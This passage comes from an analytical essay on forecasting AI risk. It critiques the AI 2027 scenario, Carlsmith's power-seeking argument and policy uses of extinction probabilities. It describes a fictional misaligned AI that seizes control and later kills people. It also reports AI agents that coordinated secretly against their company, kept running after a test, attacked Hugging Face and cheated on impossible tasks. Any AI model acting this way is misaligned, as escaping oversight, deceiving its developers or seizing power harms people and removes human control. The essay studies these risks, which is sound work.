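The AI 2027 story is mostly consistent, though its timing is strained. The AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 but waits until 2030 to kill anyone. It must therefore be confident that people won't take back control, but not yet confident that it can survive without them. Lifland admitted this might be a slightly odd combination, and that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

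*Burdensome Details* recommends being suspicious of futurists' stories and asking where each detail came from. We can similarly test which causes matter by removing a detail and checking whether the ending still follows. The vote could have been 7–3 without changing anything. The theft matters more because it brings China close enough to make slowing down look dangerous. Lifland recalled giving the AI's particular goals a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent, but many other goals could lead to the same ending.

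The killing is the step in the story with the weakest cause. Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent, since keeping people alive would take very few of its resources. But he thinks that people in the story have already permanently lost control by the end of 2027, so a reader who finds the biological weapon far-fetched does not yet have a reason to reject the rest of the story.

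The committee's vote looks like a single branch point, but the endings also differ in whether OpenBrain's attempt to fix the problem succeeds. There are four combinations, and the team wrote two of them:

| | The fix works | The fix fails |
|---|---|---|
| The committee slows down | Slowdown ending | Not written |
| The committee carries on | Not written | Race ending |

Lifland doesn't believe that slowing down for a few months is enough, though a reader who compares only the two written endings could easily conclude that it is. The team tried to write an ending that would turn out well even if alignment took longer, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic. The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain having a lead it can give up. In an online discussion of *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commenter who takes part in AI war games had come to think the race was closer than the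 story assumes, though he still considered a lead of a couple of months a reasonable guess.

The people in the story respond to events, at least until the vote. An insider leaks the memo, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The team had run about 25 tabletop exercises, which probably helped, because participants can react in ways a lone writer might not expect. After the vote, opposition achieves very little. Jedlička's objection to gradual disempowerment, that it includes too little resistance, applies here too. The team could reply that a superintelligent AI would be better at politics than its opponents, but then the ending depends on that further claim.

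An early sign helps us choose between branches only if it would differ between them. In the story, AI has roughly doubled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by January 2027. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, which seems to fit. But the doubling happens before the vote where the branches split, so it doesn't help us judge which ending is more likely.

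The numbers in CFG's scenarios show the same difficulty. Scores on METR's RE-Bench start at 0.75 in 2024 and rise by roughly 0.05 to 0.1 a year in the slow scenarios and 0.2 to 0.25 in the fast ones. After two years, the slow scenarios reach at most 0.95 and the fast ones at least 1.15, which would be enough to tell them apart. But the scores in Diplomacy and Arms Race are the same until 2027, so we would have to watch governments instead. To distinguish the AI 2027 endings, we could watch whether companies stop using a valuable system when the evidence against it is ambiguous.

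### Why detail persuades

A scenario can do well on all these criteria and still be improbable. Adding a step can only lower its probability, yet it can make the story feel more likely, especially if the step supplies a cause.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) describe asking 115 people at a 1982 forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chance of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The combination can't be more likely than the suspension, because it happens only if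 the suspension does. Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judging the chance of a cause and its effect both happening start from the chance of the effect given the cause. If an invasion had a 1 per cent chance, and would lead to a suspension 40 per cent of the time, the chance of both would be 0.4 per cent. Someone who starts from 40 per cent may not lower it enough.

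Each forecaster in this experiment saw only one version, so none gave contradictory answers. Reading about the invasion may also have reminded some of them of a route to suspension that they would otherwise have overlooked. A good scenario can teach us something this way, and we may be right to raise our estimate of its outcome after reading it. But we would then have to raise our estimate that the outcome happens by any route, and that estimate must still be at least as high as our estimate for the story.

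Scenarios also favour plans that work over plans that fail, because a success can be told as a series of likely steps, while a plan can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. If Agent-4's scheme could fail in ten independent ways, each with a 7 per cent chance, it would fail more often than not, even though no single failure would make a convincing story.

Working out how an event might happen has a similar effect. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. He argued that they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence, which makes them neglect the alternatives. According to Tešić and Hahn, later research has consistently found that explanations raise confidence.

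People who write scenarios are likely to be especially prone to this. Lifland and his colleagues worked on theirs for over a year. But Kokotajlo's median date moved from 2027 to 2028 during that time, so writing the scenario can't have outweighed everything else he learned.

Writing a second scenario that ends differently is an obvious remedy, but adding scenarios can make forecasts worse. In *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), romeo reports that spending three Sundays on a slower version changed his views slightly. In his 2005 book on expert political judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to work through several detailed futures for countries such as Canada. The experts then gave these futures probabilities that added up to more than 100 per cent, although only one could happen, and their forecasts became less accurate. The exercise did most harm to the open-minded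 experts, who usually forecast best.

Making the probabilities add up to 100 per cent removes the contradiction, as long as we leave some probability for futures that nobody has described. Thinking in numbers of cases also helps. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 per cent gave the second group a higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 per cent did. A reader could imagine 100 futures and count those in which China steals the model, then those in which China steals the model and the committee votes to carry on.

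### Carlsmith's six steps

Another way to resist the pull of a story is to cut it into steps and give each one a probability. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for the period up to 2070. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform people at important tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to gain power. Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

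| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
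| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. This was well within his own range, since he had already found that low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 per cent. The table is mainly useful for locating disagreements. If someone accepts his other estimates but puts the fifth premise at 4 per cent, the total falls to about 0.5 per cent, and we know we should be arguing about whether people could contain such systems.

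The total may also depend on how we divide the argument into premises. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but treats an AI system's awareness of its situation as a separate claim. In principle this makes no difference, but a cautious person may hesitate to give any claim more than 90 per cent. If we split a premise that she puts at 80 per cent into four claims, and she gives each 90 per cent, their product is only 66 per cent. Carlsmith tried a version with three premises to guard against this. It also gave about 5 per cent, although he noted that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

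### Shared causes and other routes

Multiplying the steps' probabilities can also understate the risk if the steps share a cause. Suppose AI is either hard to control, in which case each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening, or easy to control, in which case each has a 40 per cent chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step has a 65 per cent chance overall, and multiplying six of these gives 7.5 per cent. The chance that all six happen is actually 27 per cent, because the steps tend to happen together.

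Using conditional probabilities, as Carlsmith did, answers this objection. If the first step happens, we have some reason to think AI is hard to control, so the second should get 75 per cent. The figure rises to 89 per cent by the sixth step, and the six figures multiply to 27 per cent. The arithmetic is then correct, but people must imagine a world in which several alarming things have already happened and work out what else would be true there. Anyone who adjusts each estimate too little will get a total that is too low.

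Conditional probabilities don't address the other half of the objection, that a catastrophe might happen by a different route. Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI giving power to the wrong people, so it doesn't cover the whole risk. If two other independent routes each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of a catastrophe by at least one of the three would be about 14 per cent.

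We could instead divide the good outcome into steps. Suppose people stay in control only if developers notice the problem, agree to slow down, find a fix, check that it works and persuade their rivals to use it. If each of these five steps has an 80 per cent chance, the chance of success is 33 per cent, which sounds far more alarming than Carlsmith's 5 per cent chance of disaster. But a good outcome might not need all five steps, because the problem might be easy or never arise. Whichever outcome we divide, we have to ask whether it could happen without some of the steps.

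The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, which produced the network in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, tried to map many of these routes together. A network can show that one disputed claim affects several steps, and that several routes lead to the same outcome. But it needs many more judgements than a chain does. If an outcome depends on five yes-or-no questions, someone may have to supply 32 probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and there may be little evidence for most of them.

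### Storylines and possibilities

Some climate researchers avoid giving probabilities they can't justify. In 2018 Theodore Shepherd and colleagues proposed using storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how past events unfolded or how future ones plausibly could. They study what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without assigning the storyline a probability in advance. For example, they might take a storm that once flooded a town and ask how much worse the flood would be if the sea were two degrees warmer. The answer could help the town plan its defences even if nobody knew how often such storms would come.

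That storyline starts from a real storm and relies on well-tested physics, while AI 2027 soon goes beyond past events and tested theory. An AI storyline could stay closer to the evidence by starting from the attack on Hugging Face and changing one thing, such as letting the agents keep running after their test ended. Researchers could then examine what access the agents had, how long they could have kept it and who would have noticed.

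The philosophers Gregor Betz and Joel Katzav argue that, where the evidence doesn't justify probabilities, climate scientists should report what is possible. Betz distinguishes three kinds of possibility: those scientists have shown to be consistent with what they know, those they have ruled out, and those they have described but not yet shown to be either. These categories would separate steps that look equally solid in AI 2027. We know that AI agents can coordinate secretly against the wishes of the company running them, because they have done so. Nobody has either shown or ruled out that AI research could go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

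AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has a similar division at the end of 2026. The team considered its forecasts up to that point much better grounded than the later ones because they relied on trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. It thought the progress described for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. Forecasters can give probabilities for the earlier period and check them as the months pass, but for the later period it would often be more honest to report which steps are known to be possible and why.

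## What decisions can an unvalidated model support?

A government deciding whether to restrict AI development will probably want to know how likely a disaster is as well as how it could happen, since a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify measures that a one-in-a-million chance would not. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments shouldn't rely on any of the current estimates.

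### The case against the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is induction, which a car insurer uses when it estimates risk from past accidents. They say this doesn't work for loss of control of superintelligent AI, because the extinction of other species and the industrial revolution are not evidence about whether it will happen. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal similarly argues that an estimate based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but would cover only today's technology.

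A forecaster can also reason deductively from a model she has good grounds to trust. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and understand the physics, so they can estimate how often huge ones will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory of technological progress and government.

That leaves subjective judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts gave estimates between 0.25 and 12 per cent. The median estimate among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38 per cent. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

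Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can simply trust the forecasters with the best records, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they forecast, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. If the two forecast different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, we would need about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably which was better using a common scoring rule.

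The fault is easier to detect than this example suggests, because the example mixes the rare events with ordinary ones. Suppose the second forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance was one in a million. Her forecasts would imply a 95 per cent chance that at least one would happen, and almost certainly none would. We can't check forecasts of extinction by AI this way because nobody has 300 settled questions that resemble it, which is the problem with induction again.

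Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is about public policy. They think a government that limits people's freedom owes those people a justification that reasonable people couldn't reject. They don't object to companies or academics using the forecasts, and they accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as economic effects, where forecasters can build a track record.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for unique events can still be useful for policy. One reason, according to *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), is that doing nothing is also a choice, so someone has to decide using whatever rough and disputed probabilities there are. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* also had no large trials to draw on, but they had seen damaged seals after earlier launches. That was closer to the evidence they needed than anything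 forecasters have about extinction.

One reader of the essay pointed out that uncertainty about existential risk is a problem for both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor also claimed that restricting AI development would probably increase this risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is unclear how they can know whether a policy would raise or lower it. They could answer that the direction of an effect is sometimes easier to judge than its size, but they would then need an argument about causes, and their opponents can offer one too.

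*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates single points of failure. It favors policies that would help, or at least do no harm, if its own assumptions turned out to be wrong, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It admits that some choices don't allow this. For example, releasing models openly would help defenders if AI is an ordinary technology, but could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

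Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, allows for precaution but asks for a stronger justification when a measure acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, or bypasses the normal process of government. They would rather strengthen society's defences, partly because restrictions would keep dangerous capabilities scarce for only a few months. The value of those months depends on how fast AI is advancing, so this argument also needs a view about timing. It deals mainly with misuse. If agents escaped from a developer's own computers, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face, stronger defences elsewhere would limit the damage but wouldn't address its source.

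### Pindyck and the climate economists

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. Integrated assessment models combine a simple model of the climate with one of the economy. The US government has used three of them to estimate the social cost of carbon, the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Pindyck (2013) wrote in *Climate Change Policy* that we learn "very little" from such models.

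Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, complains that modellers invent the equation linking temperature to economic damage. In simplified form, two candidates are

$$\text{share of output left} = \frac{1}{1 + aT^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{1 + bT^3}$$

where $T$ is the warming in degrees. Suppose we choose $a$ and $b$ so that both equations give a loss of 3 per cent at three degrees. At six degrees, the first gives a loss of 11 per cent and the second 20. Some modellers deal with uncertainty by running a model thousands of times with random values of $a$. Pindyck objects that this can't make up for not knowing the equation, which is also why random inputs couldn't settle the shape of METR's trend.

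The discount rate, which sets how much less we value future harm than present harm, matters even more. Damage of $1,000 in a hundred years counts as $370 today at a rate of 1 per cent and less than $8 at 5 per cent. William Nordhaus used a fairly high rate and put the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton, while Nicholas Stern used a low rate and got results that implied more than $200. Pindyck says that someone who has chosen the rate hardly needs the model, because it then only gives their opinion a "veneer of scientific legitimacy".

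Modellers have long defended such models as a source of insight. Richard Hamming gave his 1962 textbook the motto that the purpose of computing is insight, not numbers, and in 1982 Hillard Huntington, John Weyant and James Sweeney said the same of energy models. Pindyck partly agrees. He thinks the early climate models helped economists organise their thinking, but he objects to their later use to find the best policy. The influence of the discount rate is one such insight, and it holds in all three of the government's models, whereas the government's estimate of $33 a ton changes with the rate. This defence fails if a modeller uses it to answer critics but still gives ministers a number.

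Pindyck would instead ask a range of experts directly about catastrophes. He illustrates this with a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent of output, a 10 per cent chance of losing 30 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably object that these probabilities are subjective too. Pindyck argues that a model's equations already express the modeller's opinion, so it is more honest to present that opinion in a form anyone can follow. By that standard, Carlsmith's six probabilities are a better basis for debate than a large simulation with the same guesses hidden in its code.

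### Acting on AI 2027

After finding faults in the AI 2027 timelines model, titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on it, and advised them to look for plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". Both sides accept the first premise of this advice, that the data don't determine a single curve.

The second is that people shouldn't make serious decisions using a model this weak. In the discussion below the critique, Ben West asked which less shoddy model he should use instead. Someone who stays in her job because she expects AI to develop slowly is also betting on a view of the future. Another commenter, JWS, answered that a bad formal model can be worse than none. One example was the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that Soviet output would overtake American output. Another was a paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before critics found an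 error in its spreadsheet. Both points seem right. Everyone acts on some expectation, but a formal model can make people more confident in theirs than the evidence allows.

The third premise, that robust plans exist, is the one on which the advice depends. In AI policy they may not, because someone who expects takeoff in three years should work with the present government, while someone who expects it in thirty might do better to spend years gaining expertise. Made-up values for a student's choices show what is at stake:

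| Plan | AI research is automated within five years | It takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave university now to work on AI safety | 10 | 5 |
| Finish the degree first | 4 | 8 |
| Finish the degree and work part-time | 8 | 7 |

The compromise never falls more than 2 short of the best plan, whereas leaving could fall 3 short and finishing first could fall 6 short. It also has the highest expected value if the chance of early automation is between 20 and 50 per cent. But if part-time work achieves little and the compromise is worth only 5 and 6, it never has the highest expected value, and she has to decide whether the chance of early automation is above or below a third.

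Lifland said he basically agreed that people mostly shouldn't do things that would backfire if AI took longer. He added that robust plans are hard to find without at least a vague idea of how likely each possibility is. The example supports him, though the idea can be very vague, because the person in it needs to know which side of a threshold she is on, not a date.

Gregory Lewis suggested using many models, including some in which progress stalls, and giving AI 2027 very little weight among them. That would help the student only if the weighted result fell clearly on one side of the threshold. She could at least return to university if she was wrong, but governments may not be able to undo their mistakes so easily. One commenter feared that forecasts like AI 2027 would be used to justify steps that made war between the United States and China more likely.

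### Allowing for a flawed argument

Forecasters can adjust a model's output to allow for faults that nobody has found yet. With Lifland's inputs, the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding. Lifland moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain mistakes he didn't know about and because data might run short. He used his judgement to decide the size of the adjustment.

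Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for such adjustments. Let $s$ be the probability that the argument about an event is sound, $p$ the event's probability if it is, and $q$ the event's probability if it isn't. Then

$$\text{probability of the event} = sp + (1-s)q$$

A report supplies only $p$, the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose $p$ is one in a billion, but the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the total probability, making it about a thousand times the report's figure.

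They apply this to fears that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One reassuring calculation for an American collider took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument had a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, far higher than the risk it reported, below two in a billion per year. The argument did have a gap. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions, but we could only ever observe that it had survived, however high the risk. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

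Ord and colleagues say the correction matters little when the reported probability is moderate. That is true if the argument is very likely to be sound, but few people would say so of a takeoff model. Suppose a model gives a 60 per cent chance of takeoff by some date, and we think it has a 30 per cent chance of being sound. If our estimate without the model would have been 10 per cent, the total is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7$, or 25 per cent. If it would have been 40 per cent, the total is 46 per cent. In both cases, our estimate without the model gets 70 per cent of the weight. The same applies to a reassuring model, such as one that puts AI below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

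A second argument helps protect against errors in the first if it doesn't share the same weaknesses. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider argued that any black holes would evaporate, that they would lose their charge only if our physics was also wrong in another way, and that stable ones would already have destroyed stars we can still see. Each argument applies if the one before it fails. Takeoff models built on the same growth equation offer much less protection.

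### Looking for where a plan fails

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that analysts can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking experts for probabilities. One such method came from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In 1993 Steven Bankes distinguished between using a model to combine established facts into a stand-in for the real system and using one to explore what would follow from different guesses. He called the second use exploratory modelling. As in robustness analysis, the modeller runs many versions of the model and looks for what they share.

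Robert Lempert, Bankes and others turned this into a method for choosing policies, called robust decision making. The analyst starts with a proposed plan and simulates it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. She picks out the futures where it does badly and looks for what they have in common. Then she changes the plan to deal with that weakness and repeats the process. RAND researchers used this method with a water agency in Southern California and found its plan was most vulnerable to a combination of drier weather, a loss of imported water and less rain soaking into the ground. The agency could watch for those conditions without first agreeing on how likely they were.

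A simple version for AI might test a plan in which a regulator inspects companies every six months and limits the use of AI if it is making research at least twice as fast. The limits take another six months to impose, and the plan counts as a failure if AI reaches a tenfold speed-up before they take effect. In the worst case, AI passes the twofold mark just after an inspection, so the limits take effect a year later. If the speed-up doubles at a steady rate, the plan then fails when each doubling takes less than about five months. With monthly reports, the longest delay falls to seven months, and the plan fails only if each doubling takes less than about three months.

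The analyst should also vary the equation. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the original plan fails even when the first doubling takes seven months, because the speed-up reaches 8 after ten and a half months and passes 10 soon afterwards. With monthly reports, the regulator would act when the speed-up was only 4. The analyst can make these comparisons without knowing the year in which takeoff begins.

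Pindyck's complaint about arbitrary equations still partly applies to exploratory modelling. His main target was averaging over such equations to produce an expected result, which exploratory modelling doesn't do, but an analyst can still only test futures that someone has thought to include. The share of futures in which a plan fails also can't be read as the probability of failure, because an analyst could change that share by adding more versions of one model. And if every plan fails in some future, someone still has to judge which failures are most likely or worst.

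### What a mechanism offers without a date

To judge a policy, we need an estimate of its effect, which the probability of a catastrophe doesn't provide. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay imagined a case in which astronomers were certain to deflect any large asteroid. The chance of an impact would then be almost zero, but it would be a mistake to conclude that nobody needed to deflect asteroids. To estimate a policy's effect, we need to know which link in the mechanism it acts on.

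In Ord's version of Jones's equation, limiting the stock of chips would slow progress but wouldn't change whether it runs away. In the earlier example where efficiency became infinite after five years, halving a fixed stock of chips would delay this to almost nine years. A government that accepted this model would use the limit to delay the acceleration while it took other measures. If research also needs chips for experiments, and extra AI researchers can't make up for a shortage, the same limit might end the acceleration. It would therefore be useful to know how much a laboratory's progress slows when it has fewer chips per researcher, which companies could measure now.

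The attack on Hugging Face, which began with accidentally impossible tasks, suggests some less demanding precautions. A developer can check that tasks are possible before assigning them, let agents report that they are stuck, and record how often agents cheat when they can't succeed. These steps are worth taking whether superintelligence is two years away or fifty. In Parker's terms, a model might be adequate for choosing what to monitor but inadequate for forecasting when superintelligence will arrive.

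### When timing or size decides

Some choices do depend on when takeoff happens. Suppose a government can set up a thorough inspectorate in five years or an improvised one in six months, and can't afford both. If takeoff comes in 2028, the thorough one will be too late. If it comes in 2035, the improvised one may have wasted money and trust. To choose between them, the government needs to know roughly how fast the feedback loop is running, not just how it works.

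Other choices depend on the size of the risk. Suppose a restriction would halve the chance of extinction, and a government considers it justified only if it removes at least one percentage point of risk. The restriction meets that threshold under the AI experts' median estimate of 3 per cent, where it removes 1.5 points, but not under the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent, where it removes 0.19. If the restriction were less burdensome, so that removing a tenth of a point was enough to justify it, it would be justified under either estimate, and the government could act without deciding which group to believe.

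When the disagreement does matter, a government can try to reduce it first. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making this a policy goal, for example by funding research on risks and monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. But gathering evidence takes time, and whether a government can safely wait depends on how soon the danger might arrive.
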